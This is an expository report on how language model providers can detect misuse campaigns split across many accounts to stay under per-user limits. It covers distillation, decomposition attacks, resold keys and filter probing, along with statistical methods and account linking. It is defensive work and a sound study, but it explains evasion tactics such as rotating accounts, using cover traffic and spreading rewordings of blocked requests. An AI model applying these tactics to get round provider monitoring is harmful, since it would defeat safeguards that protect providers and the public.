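# Detecting Coordinated Attacks on Language Model Services That Stay Below Per-User Limits

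## How attacks stay below per-user limits, and what behaviour analytics adds

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run large language models on their own servers and sell access through chat applications and through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let customers' software call the model. These providers forbid certain uses, such as attacking computer networks or copying the model itself, but most of their enforcement controls apply to one account at a time. An attacker can stay within the limits by spreading the work over many accounts or many separate conversations. The provider then has to find the attack in the combined traffic. Many of the ideas for doing so come from corporate security, where firms have long profiled the behaviour of their employees and machines.

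### What a provider can observe

A request is one input to the model together with the model's answer, and is the smallest thing a provider records. A session is one conversation, or one run of an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps), and has its own context. Requests arrive under an account, which software accesses with a secret string called an API key. An account may be used by one person, by a firm with thousands of staff, or by a firm whose product passes on requests from its own users. An entity is anything whose behaviour the provider can profile: an account, an API key, a device, a network range, a payment instrument or an organisation.

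Providers know least about the end users of their business customers. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that businesses attach a "safety identifier" to each request, which is a scrambled username or email address that stays the same for each end user. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, gives end users an abuse score using a field that the customer fills in. Both schemes depend on the customer being honest, because a customer who is the attacker can supply any identifiers they like.

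A per-user threshold is a limit on volume, or on suspicion raised by content, that applies to one account at a time. The "user" may be an organisation or part of one. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists volume limits for each organisation, while Mistral AI's *Usage limits* lists rate limits for each workspace, a subdivision of an organisation. Anthropic caps requests per minute, tokens per minute (a token is a word or a piece of one) and monthly spending, which is limited to $500 on its Start tier and $200,000 on its Scale tier. It also has a "ramp limit" on how fast an organisation's usage may grow. New organisations may start with lower limits than these while they build up a history, which Anthropic describes as part of its fraud and abuse prevention.

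Content thresholds are triggered by suspicious requests. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) grades requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high grades gets an error and a warning email, and if it continues past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to the model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar rule for suspicious hacking activity. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* considers how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic and how severe it is. OpenAI blocks a single end user when it is highly confident of a violation, but otherwise these rules mostly depend on the number of suspicious requests. An attacker can therefore stay below a content threshold in the same way as a volume threshold, by spreading requests across accounts.

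### A small example

All the numbers here are illustrative. A provider allows each account 1,000 requests a day and sends an account to human review after five flagged requests in a week. An attacker wants 100,000 answers a day, and a classifier flags 1,000 of the attacker's requests a week as suspicious. The attacker can run 100 accounts at the daily limit or 1,000 accounts at 100 requests a day each.

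| Illustrative figures | 100 accounts | 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per account per day | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of the volume limit in use | 100% | 10% |
| Flagged requests per account per week | 10 | 1 |
| Accounts sent to review | 100 | 0 |
| Total requests per day | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The table assumes that flags are spread evenly across the accounts. If they fell at random, about four of the 1,000 accounts would collect five flags, and a reviewer would see nothing obvious connecting these small accounts.

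If *n* accounts each use a fraction *f* of a limit *L*, together they send *n* × *f* × *L* requests. The limit caps the requests from each account, *f* × *L*, but not the number of accounts, *n*. An attacker who lowers *f* therefore needs more accounts to send the same number of requests, and accounts are not free. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, point out that an attacker who rotates accounts must keep registering new ones and finding new means of payment or verification, and that the rotation may itself create anomalies across the platform.

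Defenders use those anomalies to look for campaigns. A campaign is all the requests that one attacker or coordinated group makes towards one aim. An aggregate pattern is a regularity that is visible across many accounts or sessions but not in any one of them. To find the pattern, the provider usually needs a linkable group, meaning a set of requests or accounts that it can connect from what it observes. Without such a link, a large total is weak evidence of an attack, because a popular programming tutorial could also bring in 1,000 new customers who each send 100 requests a day.

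### Four kinds of campaign

Campaigns differ in what the attacker spreads out, and so in what is left for the provider to find.

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which laboratories routinely do with their own models. A distillation attack collects those answers at scale and without permission, so the attacker mainly has to spread volume. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese companies, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Fox News, in *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, that the collection lasted weeks to months. Spread over weeks, 670 exchanges would not trip a volume threshold, although an average hides the busiest accounts. Some collectors may not try to keep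 their usage low, since *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, tells providers to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage.

Content thresholds are not much help against distillation either. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, which any honest customer might request. The campaign becomes detectable when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on that prompt, all aimed at the same narrow capability. Even this total may be only part of the campaign, since NSA, CISA and FBI report that the companies spread their work over several providers and routes to avoid detection at any single point.

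An attacker with stolen or resold access uses other people's identities. Red Canary, a security firm, lists what an intruder can do after compromising a customer's Azure OpenAI service, including running up the customer's bill and submitting illegal content in the customer's name. The intruder's requests count against the victim's volume limit, which leaves plenty of room if the victim is a large firm. Requests that are harmless in themselves don't trigger the content threshold either. The provider can still compare the account's activity with its past behaviour, and can look for the same tools or network addresses under the keys of unrelated customers.

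Resale makes per-account counts even less informative. A reseller sells access to a pool of accounts, and each buyer's requests are spread across many accounts that other buyers also use, so a per-account count measures a mixture of buyers' activity. Anthropic describes one such network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a February 2026 letter in which OpenAI also told a US House of Representatives committee about networks of unauthorised resellers. The pool itself may still be detectable through signs such as shared payment methods or more use of a subscription than one subscriber could plausibly make.

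In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers outside the service. In the version that Brown and colleagues study, a weak model without safeguards splits the task and combines the answers, while a strong model with safeguards answers the pieces. They cite a real case in which people who applied for remote jobs under false identities asked a model for cover letters and for answers to interview questions. The content threshold does not catch such an attack, because no single piece is suspicious. A volume limit would not catch it either, since the experiments allowed twelve calls to the strong model per task, which would pass unnoticed even from one account.

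Adding up the traffic can help reveal distillation but not decomposition, because twelve ordinary requests are too few to stand out in any total. The attack shows only in how the contents of the requests relate, which is visible only when someone reads them side by side. Cross-session correlation means judging requests from separate sessions together because something links them. A stateful monitor is one whose decision on a request depends on earlier requests. The stateful monitor that Brown and colleagues test assumes that all of an attacker's requests come from one stable account. If the attacker changes accounts, the provider first has to find which requests can be linked.

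Repeated probing of safety filters differs from the other attacks because individual requests do set off the classifier. The attacker sends many rewordings of a forbidden request to learn which of them gets through. From one account, the blocked attempts would soon add up to a warning. Spread over many accounts, each has only one or two, as in the right-hand column of the table, and the volume is trivial. The provider sees a series of near-identical blocked requests from accounts that otherwise seem unconnected, perhaps followed by one that the filter let pass. This pattern is inferred from how providers count violations, not from a reported campaign, so it is harder to say how common it is.

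### User and entity behaviour analytics

User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) profiles the normal behaviour of users and other entities and scores departures from it. The methods began in marketing, to predict what consumers would buy, and *Protection of an information system by artificial intelligence* (2018) traces the field's foundations to the rise of online platforms such as Netflix and Amazon. Security teams later used the methods to detect corporate insiders, who already have passwords and so set off no alarm by logging in. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey of research on insider threats, describes the basic method, which is to model legitimate behaviour as a baseline profile and score new activity by its distance from that profile. More generally, a baseline is the expected behaviour to which one compares an entity or a group.

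The research firm Gartner gave the field its name. It published a market guide to "user behavior analytics" in 2014, according to *Protection of an information system by artificial intelligence*. The title had become "User and Entity Behavior Analytics" by October 2015, when the software vendor Varonis (2015) announced its inclusion in a new edition. Rapid7's *What is User and Entity Behavior Analytics?* explains that "entity" was added because routers, servers and applications can be compromised as well as individual users. *PHOENI2X* (2023), a paper on a European cyber-resilience project, also counts whole organisations as entities.

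The 2018 edition of Gartner's *Market Guide for User and Entity Behavior Analytics* (Sadowski, Litan and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account of how these products work. It describes tools that collect event logs, build a profile of each user and entity, and compare new activity with both the entity's own past and its peers. The tools then produce a risk score, usually from zero to 100, so that analysts can begin with the riskiest entities instead of working through alerts one by one. A tool that learns only what is normal can identify unusual behaviour, but an analyst has to judge whether it is malicious.

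Much of this carries over to a model provider, but a provider knows less about its customers than an employer knows about its staff. An employer's UEBA tools draw on personnel databases and company directories, which give each person a role and therefore a natural set of peers. A model provider has only what the customer typed into a registration form, plus payment details and technical traces. It may not know whether two accounts belong to the same person, and an attacker who controls both has good reason to hide it.

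Model providers may also lack the account history that behaviour analytics needs. The classic corporate case is an account that behaves honestly for months and then suddenly changes. Stolen API keys fit this pattern quite well, but accounts that an attacker opened for a campaign do not. Sadowski and colleagues warn that a user or a peer group can be bad from the start of profiling, in which case continued bad behaviour matches the baseline and raises no alarm. This is a caveat for an employer, but close to the normal situation for a model provider facing thousands of fraudulent accounts. They also advise buyers to allow at least 30 days for a trial in which the tool learns their data, and a disposable account may not last that long. Finally, they caution that developers, who are the people who buy API access, behave too irregularly for profiling to work well on them.

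The "entity" part of user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) probably matters more here than the "user" part. A new account has no history, but the payment card, network range or device behind it may have one, and may have been used with 50 other accounts. Comparing a new account with its peers also still works, provided that the peers are not part of the same campaign. However, the usual corporate product ranks entities one at a time by how unusual each looks, so the provider has to score accounts as a group if every account in a campaign looks ordinary.

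### Noticing, identifying and stopping

Detection involves noticing that a campaign exists and identifying which accounts belong to it. The next step is stopping the campaign, which means preventing the attacker from achieving their aim. A provider can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next.

A provider can notice a campaign without knowing who is behind it, for example from a flood of near-copies of one prompt. Identifying the accounts involved is harder because the provider must judge each one, and some honest customers will resemble the attacker's accounts. The false positive rate for accounts is the share of honest accounts that a detector flags. Suppose a service has one million honest accounts and 1,000 hostile ones, and its detector has a false positive rate of one in a thousand. Even if the detector catches every hostile account, it also flags 1,000 honest ones. Resale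 complicates this further, since an account can belong to a campaign while many of its requests do not.

Correctly identifying the accounts behind an attack does not always stop it. Anthropic found that the proxy networks replaced banned accounts with new ones, and NSA, CISA and FBI describe campaigns that switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Some defences do not require a complete list of accounts. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected collectors, and Anthropic has tightened verification for the types of account that attackers exploited most. The natural measure of how well a defence stops attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attack tasks that the attacker completes despite it.

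How quickly the provider must act depends on the type of attack. Interrupting a distillation attack halfway still denies the attacker the other half of the answers. But for decomposition attacks, Brown and colleagues count the defender as successful only if it flags the attack before the attacker can complete the harmful task, which may take no more than a dozen requests.

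## Why many small deviations can be visible together

A campaign whose accounts all look ordinary can still move an average far enough for the provider to notice. When the provider averages over many accounts, most of the chance variation cancels out, but a deviation the campaign's accounts share does not. How well this works depends on which accounts are averaged and whether honest accounts vary independently.

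### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a provider scores each of its 100,000 accounts on how repetitive the account's prompts are. Honest accounts' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) of 1. A campaign runs 2,000 of the accounts, and these score 0.5 SD higher on average.

The provider first flags every account that scores above a threshold of 4. Only about 3 in 100,000 honest accounts score that high by chance, so the provider flags about three of the 98,000 honest accounts. A campaign account is about seven times as likely to score above 4, but the expected number flagged among all 2,000 is only about 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 2 would flag about 134 campaign accounts, along with about 2,230 honest ones.

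Averaging the scores works better, because the mean of *n* independent scores varies by chance with an SD of only 1/√*n*, called its standard error. Over all 100,000 accounts the standard error is 0.0032, while the campaign raises the expected mean by 2,000 × 0.5 / 100,000, or 0.01. The expected mean is therefore about 3.2 standard errors above its normal value, and this ratio is the test's *z*. Without a campaign, *z* would reach 3.2 less than once in a thousand tests. But the observed *z* varies by about 1 around its expected value, so an alarm set at 3 would miss this campaign more than four times in ten.

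Now suppose that all 2,000 campaign accounts paid with cards from the same issuer, and that 3,000 honest customers did too. Within this segment of 5,000 accounts, the expected mean is 0.2 and the standard error is 0.014, which gives a *z* of 14. In general, if *m* of the *n* accounts in a group each score *d* too high, the expected *z* is *m* × *d* / √*n*. Honest accounts increase *n* but not *m*, so including the 95,000 accounts outside the segment would lower *z*.

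Spreading the same work over 2,000 accounts instead of 200 gets the attacker past the account threshold but does not change the segment's average. With 200 accounts that each score 5 SD too high, *z* for the segment would again be 14, but the 4-SD threshold would catch about 168 of them.

Cover traffic is more useful to the attacker, because it reduces the deviation itself. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tests detectors of distillation attacks against real chat traffic. When half of the colluding accounts' prompts were natural, the detection rate of one test fell from 0.85 to between 0.21 and 0.24. On weeks of traffic not used to develop the test, the rate fell to zero.

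### Variation that accounts share

The standard error of 1/√*n* assumes that the accounts' chance variations are independent. But customers of a language model often change their behaviour together, for example when a new model comes out or when universities hold exams. Suppose that such events move every account's score up or down together, with an SD of 0.05. Since a single account's score has an SD of 1, the correlation between any two accounts is only about 0.0025. Even so, averaging over more accounts does not reduce this shared variation. If its SD is *s*, the SD of the mean is √(*s*² + 1/*n*), which never falls below *s*.

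The *z* for the mean over all accounts drops from 3.2 to 0.2, so the campaign can no longer be detected there. The *z* for the segment drops from 14 to about 3.8, which would still attract attention.

| Accounts in the average (illustrative) | Campaign accounts among them | Expected mean | *z* if accounts are independent | *z* with shared variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.01 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
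| The segment of 5,000 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 14 | 3.8 |
| A random 5,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| The campaign's 2,000 alone | 2,000 | 0.5 | 22 | 9.1 |

Choosing the right group therefore matters more than pooling the most data. The mean over all accounts is also very sensitive to the provider's estimate of normal behaviour. If that estimate were too low by 0.01, the test would give a *z* of 3.2 even with no campaign.

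The provider can also compare a segment with all other accounts. If an event moves all accounts equally, subtracting the mean of the other 95,000 accounts removes its effect, and *z* for the segment recovers to almost 14. The mean over all accounts has no such comparison group, so the provider can compare it only with past values. Subtraction does not remove variation specific to the segment. For example, if the card issuer is popular with students, exam season will affect the segment but not the other accounts. If that kind of variation has an SD of 0.05, *z* stays near 3.8.

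Some evidence from chat traffic suggests that honest accounts move together only slightly. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* compares real weeks with artificial ones in which the queries were shuffled across accounts. After allowing for each account's favourite topics and the week's general drift, its measure of coordination was only 1.14 times as high in the real weeks as in the shuffled ones. But honest customers sometimes coordinate deliberately. When the same study simulated a harmless evaluation of a model, the detector flagged it 97% of the time when it was run from ten accounts and 42% of the time when it was run from three.

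### Searching many segments

The provider rarely knows in advance that the campaign's accounts share a card issuer, so it has to test many segments. The more it tests, the higher the largest *z* will be by chance. The extreme case is to pick accounts by the score being tested. Among 100,000 honest accounts, the 5,000 with the highest scores average about 2.06, which would give a *z* of 146 with no campaign. The provider therefore has to define its segments by other traits, such as card issuer or registration date, and count how many it has tested.

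The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of segments. Suppose the provider sorts accounts by country, registration week and client software, with 50 values of each (again illustrative), giving 125,000 segments. To keep the chance of any false alarm across the search at 5%, each segment must reach a *z* of about 4.9, whereas a single planned test would need only 1.6. The segment with a *z* of 14 passes easily. If segment-specific variation reduces its *z* to 3.8, it would pass in a search of about 800 segments but not in one of 125,000. Searching many segments therefore has little effect on detecting a strong signal, but can prevent detection when shared variation has already weakened the signal.

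A scan statistic is the largest test value over many candidate groups, and statisticians use it to look for patterns such as disease clusters on a map. Using one critical value for all groups makes larger clusters harder to detect, because small groups usually far outnumber large ones and raise the critical value for every group. *Optimal and fast detection of spatial clusters with scan statistics* (2010) sorts the groups by size and gives each size its own critical value, which makes the search optimal for both small and large clusters. *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (2021) reports that, with a suitable calibration of this kind, searching over an unknown location loses some power, but searching over an unknown size as well loses little more. Both results concern regular shapes such as intervals or regions of a plane. Customer segments are less regular,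 so the same benefits may not fully carry over to them.

Testing fewer groups also preserves statistical power. *Calibrating the scan statistic* (2020) scans a sparse set of intervals chosen so that any possible interval is close to one of them, then applies a weighted Bonferroni correction. This needs no simulation and works for any distribution of the noise. A provider could similarly test weeks and months of registration dates instead of every possible date range.

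The problem is much worse if the provider links accounts into a network, for example by shared cards and devices, and then searches every connected part of it, because the number of candidates grows extremely fast. *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs* (2022) shows that uncorrected methods find large, high-scoring subsets even in pure noise. These methods compare the share of significant accounts in a subset with the share expected for a typical subset. The proposed correction compares it with the largest share expected among all subsets of the same size when nothing is wrong.

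A provider can also estimate how large a *z* the search would find by chance. It shuffles the segment labels among the accounts, repeats the entire search, and records the largest *z*, perhaps a thousand times. The real result is significant if few of the shuffled searches produce a *z* at least as large. However, shuffling also removes innocent similarities between accounts in the same segment, so the student customers of one card issuer might still look like a campaign. The provider can check for this by repeating the search on ordinary past weeks, which contain such similarities.

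### Higher criticism

If the campaign's accounts share no trait that the provider records, no segment will isolate them, but the provider can still check whether the whole collection of scores contains too many moderately high values. The statistician John Tukey illustrated the idea with a researcher who ran 250 tests and found 11 significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey called this assessment of a whole set of tests "higher criticism". Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, turned it into a general test that checks many significance levels instead of only 5%.

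The provider first gives each of its *n* accounts a *p*-value, which is the probability that an honest account would score at least as high. It sorts these from smallest to largest, so that *pᵢ* is the *i*-th smallest. If every account is honest, about a fraction *pᵢ* of them should have *p*-values that small, while the fraction that actually does is *i*/*n*. The higher criticism statistic is the largest standardised gap between the two:

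HC = the maximum over *i* of √*n* × (*i*/*n* − *pᵢ*) / √(*pᵢ* × (1 − *pᵢ*))

HC usually takes its maximum over the smaller half of the *p*-values. Because it is a maximum, it needs a higher critical value than a single *z* does. The very smallest *p*-values can also make HC very large by chance, so Donoho and Jin recommend a version that leaves out *p*-values below 1/*n*. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) gives simulated critical values for 125,000 tests. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, the critical value is 4.75 for the original version and 3.30 for the modified one. For a 1% chance, the values are 9.92 and 3.99.

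Higher criticism is not the best choice for the example above. The largest expected gap there is about 2.6, below the critical value, while the plain mean gives a *z* of 3.2. It works better when a campaign is rarer and its accounts deviate more. Donoho and Jin simulated a million scores and raised 1,000 of them by 2.04 SD. If each score represented an account, the mean would give a *z* of only 2.0. When the signal is faint, the most informative place to count is above twice the shift, which here is 4.08. About 22 honest accounts would score that high by chance, give or take 5, and the campaign would add about 21 more, bringing the total to 43, a clear excess. In the 2015 review, which repeats the simulation with almost the same settings, the higher criticism statistic cleanly separates runs with a signal from runs without one.

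From that count, the provider has good evidence that a campaign exists but no good way to tell which accounts belong to it. About half of the 43 accounts are honest, and nearly 980 of the campaign's 1,000 accounts are among the million others.

### Detectable but not identifiable

Donoho and Jin map out when this happens. They write the campaign's share of all accounts as *n*^(−β), with β between 1/2 and 1, so that a larger β means a rarer campaign. They write the shift of each campaign account, in SDs, as √(2*r* ln *n*), so that a larger *r* means a stronger signal. The detection boundary is the value of *r* that separates possible from impossible detection:

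- ρ(β) = β − 1/2, for 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4
- ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², for 3/4 < β < 1

If *r* exceeds ρ(β), the best possible test makes almost no errors once *n* is large enough. If *r* is smaller, every test fails, meaning that its false alarm rate and miss rate add up to nearly 1. The best test requires knowing β and *r* in advance, which no defender does. Higher criticism requires neither value and also succeeds whenever *r* exceeds ρ(β).

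The provider can also tell which accounts are the unusual ones if *r* is above a second, higher boundary, which lies roughly at *r* = β. About *n*^(1−*q*) honest accounts score above a threshold of √(2*q* ln *n*), and they outnumber the campaign's *n*^(1−β) accounts unless *q* is larger than β. Most campaign accounts score above a threshold that high only if *r* also exceeds β. When *r* is between ρ(β) and β, a provider can detect a campaign but cannot identify its members from their scores.

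For an illustrative campaign of 100 accounts among 100,000, β is 0.6. The formulas give a detection boundary at a shift of about 1.5 SD and an identification boundary at about 3.7 SD. Detecting the campaign from the highest score alone, or with a standard procedure that flags individual accounts while limiting the share of false flags, would require a shift of about 1.8 SD. These methods are as good as higher criticism for very rare campaigns (β of 3/4 or more) and worse for larger ones.

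The boundaries describe what happens as *n* grows without limit, and detection in real samples can fall well short of them. Donoho and Jin warn that the sample sizes needed close to the boundary "can become enormous". With 100,000 accounts and a shift of 1.5 SD, the largest expected gap is about 0.6, well below the critical value of 3.3. The shift would have to be roughly 2.5 SD for higher criticism to be likely to detect this campaign.

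The earlier example with 2,000 accounts is outside this map because its β is about 0.34. The dividing line at β = 1/2 corresponds to √*n* accounts, or about 316 out of 100,000. Campaigns larger than that can show up in a plain average, while smaller ones generally show up only among the high scores. For the larger campaigns, *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) gives the boundary as a shift of *n*^(β − 1/2), which is about 0.16 SD in this example. The campaign's shift of 0.5 SD is well above that boundary if the accounts are independent.

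Higher criticism needs that assumption as well. Hall and Jin (2010), in *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise*, found that the standard version performs poorly when the noise is correlated, because it ignores how the scores relate to each other. They also show that a defender who knows the pattern of correlation can use it to do better than with independent noise. If the noise is perfectly correlated, the defender can subtract it, as in the comparison between a segment and everyone else. If the pattern is unknown and the correlation is strong, testing only the highest score may be safer, since *Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence* (2008) finds that this simpler test still works under much more dependence.

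The *p*-values must also be accurate, especially the small ones. In a leukaemia data set that Donoho and Jin analyse in their review, higher criticism gave an overall *p*-value of about 0.00005 when they assumed normally distributed noise, but about 0.01 when they shuffled the data. Customer behaviour scores are unlikely to fit a normal distribution any better than gene measurements do. Disease surveillance avoids the normal assumption by ranking today's count against past counts from the same place, and a provider could similarly rank an account's score against its own past scores. But with 30 days of history, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/31, which is far too large to reveal an excess of extreme scores.

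### A precedent in password guessing

Network defenders faced the same problem years before language models. Many servers accept remote logins through a protocol called SSH, and attackers try to guess the passwords. Standard tools ban any network address that fails too often, so attackers spread their guesses over many addresses. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes a system that received 216 login attempts from 138 different addresses in 32 hours. No address failed often enough to be banned, but together they were working through an alphabetical list of usernames that began at "aaa".

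Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, searched for such attacks in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's login records from 2005 to 2012. The records cover 2,243 servers, 4,364 valid users and about 12.9 million login attempts, of which 5.4 million used passwords. They first removed the easy cases, 7,476 addresses that had failed at least 20 times on one server within an hour and had never succeeded.

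Javed and Paxson's site-wide statistic is the number of failures in each batch of 100 login attempts. Counting by batch instead of by hour avoids giving two failures out of four at a quiet time the same weight as 25 out of 50. In normal conditions, a batch averaged about seven failures, with a standard deviation of 4.2. If logins failed independently, the standard deviation would have been only about 2.6. The extra variation arises because some users fail more often than others, and because one failure changes the odds of the next. Javed and Paxson used the beta-binomial distribution, which allows for this variation, to predict how often the detector would raise a false alarm.

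The detector adds up excess failures from batch to batch, and the researchers set it to catch a rise of ten failures per batch. The model predicted about two false alarms a year, or 16 over the whole period, and the detector raised 12 when they ran it on data with the attacks removed. It would typically detect an attack after about 50 guesses. The researchers discarded an alarm as the work of a single attacker if it vanished once they left out the address with the most failures, which happened about three-quarters of the time.

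An alarm shows only that something happened during a certain period, so the researchers had to find the addresses responsible in a separate step. They first ruled out any address that had previously logged in successfully under the same username or one that differed by a single character. They then searched the remaining addresses for "coordination glue", their term for signs that several addresses were trying the same servers or usernames. Much of this step was manual. Javed and Paxson explain that this is almost inherent in the problem, because anyone who could confidently recognise the participants individually would not need the site-wide statistic.

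The researchers flagged 99 periods as attacks, nine of which were false alarms. In 62 of the other 90, the attacking addresses tried a common set of servers, and in 25 they all tried the username "root". Only three had no recognisable link between the addresses. The researchers grouped the 90 periods into 35 campaigns, involving 9,306 addresses, and estimate that they wrongly blamed only 37 harmless addresses. Two campaigns broke in, and the laboratory had apparently never noticed one of them.

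These results are good, but they don't show that most of the campaigns required aggregate detection. Every campaign was slow on any single server, with about two guesses per hour from each address, but a detector that counted each address's failures across the whole network could have caught many of them. Javed and Paxson name three campaigns that would have evaded that kind of detector too. In one of these, 1,734 addresses each made fewer than six guesses an hour and attacked just five servers. The researchers also had no independent record of the attacks, so they could not determine how many their detector missed. To check the addresses it flagged, they mostly looked at whether each one ever logged in successfully later.

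Later work has kept the separation between noticing an attack and attributing it. Ghiütte, Griffioen and Doerr, in *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, link addresses in a different way, by assuming that an attacker will run the same software from every address. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) makes the separation strict. Its first stage scores each time interval using only aggregate data, with no account names. After the scores are fixed, the second stage checks which accounts keep appearing in the suspicious intervals. The method does not treat an account as suspicious just for being active, or an odd interval alone as proof of coordination.

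A model provider could most directly use this design to detect attackers who repeatedly probe its safety filters, because a blocked request resembles a failed login. To detect distillation, the provider must choose a statistic that honest customers can also affect, such as the share of traffic on a narrow topic. The laboratory could also use past logins to rule out most of its legitimate users, but a model provider cannot do this for new accounts.

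## Recording activity and linking accounts to entities

A provider can group accounts only by traits it has recorded. The 2,000 campaign accounts in the earlier example stood out because they paid with cards from the same issuer, and a provider that had not stored the issuer could not have tested that segment. So the provider has to decide in advance what to log. It then has to work out which accounts belong to the same person or organisation. Both tasks reduce its customers' privacy.

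### What to log

Most of the useful fields are by-products of serving a request and billing for it.

| Field | What it can help the provider find | Does it need content? |
|---|---|---|
| Time of each request | Accounts that start, pause and stop together | No |
| Model requested | Accounts that all switch to a new model at once | No |
| Input and output tokens | Accounts with the same unusual ratio of question to answer | No |
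| Tool calls (searches, programs or other actions that the model asks for) | Agents that go through the same steps | Not for counts, but yes for the details of each call |
| Safety filter scores | Probing of the filters, and repeated near misses | Yes, once, to compute the score |
| Prompt hashes | Exact copies of a prompt | Yes, once |
| Prompt embeddings | Rewordings of a prompt | Yes, once |
| Network address and range | Accounts behind the same connection | No |
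| Client (the software that sends the requests) | Accounts that run the same script | No |
| Sign-up details | Accounts opened in a burst or with similar email addresses | No |
| Payment details | Accounts with the same payer | No |

A hash is a short code computed from a text. Identical texts have the same hash, but changing one character changes the whole hash, so a template filled in with a new name each time gives a new hash each time. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Similar texts have similar embeddings, so comparing embeddings detects rewordings, but it also matches honest customers who happen to ask the same question.

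Providers sometimes call everything except the prompt and the answer "metadata", whether or not it is derived from customer content. OpenAI separates "system data", such as account, billing and usage records that contain no customer content, from metadata that it derives from content, such as classifier outputs. It keeps the derived metadata in the same abuse monitoring logs as the prompts. The distinction matters because a provider that may not analyse prompts cannot produce filter scores, hashes or embeddings. A provider that may analyse prompts but not store them can produce all three, but must then determine whether it may keep the results.

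System data alone is quite useful for detecting stolen keys and distillation, where the signs include sudden growth, synchronised timing and shared payment cards. But it shows only that something is unusual. Lu, Johnson and Kumar, in *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics*, describe a Cloudflare product that finds unusual accounts from the cost of their sessions. They concede that the product shows an administrator that an account broke its pattern but not why, and Cloudflare is now building a classifier that sorts prompts by type. Decomposition attacks leave almost no trace in system data because they use only a dozen or so ordinary calls.

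A provider can answer some questions about content without storing it. The software company Elastic built an experimental proxy that sits between an application and its model and logs the latest message, the answer and any filter result. One of Elastic's searches finds connections that sent more than 50 requests with more than ten distinct prompts in an hour. Elastic runs this search on stored prompts, but hashes of the prompts would be enough to count how many are distinct.

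### From accounts to entities

Entity resolution means deciding which records refer to the same real-world thing. For a model provider, each record is an account, and two accounts match if the same person or organisation operates both. The field grew out of official statistics. According to *A Primer on the Data Cleaning Pipeline* (2023), Dunn wrote about record keeping for statistical agencies in 1946, Newcombe and colleagues proposed one of the first algorithms in 1959, and Fellegi and Sunter formalised entity resolution in 1969.

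A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, which is too many to compare, so the provider first has to choose which pairs to check. Blocking restricts the comparison to pairs that have something in common. *Efficient and Effective ER with Progressive Blocking* (2020) describes the standard version, in which each value gets its own block and a record goes into the block of every value it contains. A provider could have one block for each card, one for each network range and one for each prompt hash. Two accounts that share no blocked value are never compared, however similar they are otherwise. Any blocking method that discards pairs will also discard some true matches, and *SC-Block* (2023) treats the trade-off between fewer comparisons and missed matches as the central problem of blocking.

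For each candidate pair, the provider then weighs the evidence. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) sets out the Fellegi–Sunter method in terms of two probabilities. Let *m* be the probability of seeing a given pattern of agreement when the two records match, and *u* the probability of seeing it when they do not. The matching weight is log *m* − log *u*, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio *m*/*u*. If the fields are independent once we know whether the pair matches, the provider can multiply their ratios:

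posterior odds = prior odds × (*m*₁/*u*₁) × (*m*₂/*u*₂) × (*m*₃/*u*₃) × …

The prior odds are the odds that two randomly chosen accounts match. Splink, linkage software published by the UK's Ministry of Justice, adds base-2 logarithms instead of multiplying, so each extra point of weight doubles the odds.

Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds on the weight. Pairs above the upper one are links, pairs below the lower one are non-links, and a person reviews the pairs in between. As *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains, once the user fixes the acceptable rates of false links and missed links, no other rule sends fewer pairs to review. The false positive rate is the share of non-matching *pairs* that the method links, so with 500 billion pairs even a very low rate produces many false links.

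Statisticians usually estimate *m* and *u* from unlabelled pairs with an algorithm that alternates between guessing which pairs match and re-estimating the probabilities from those guesses. A model provider could also use campaigns it has already confirmed, but these include only the campaigns it managed to catch, so it would probably overestimate how often one operator's accounts share a card.

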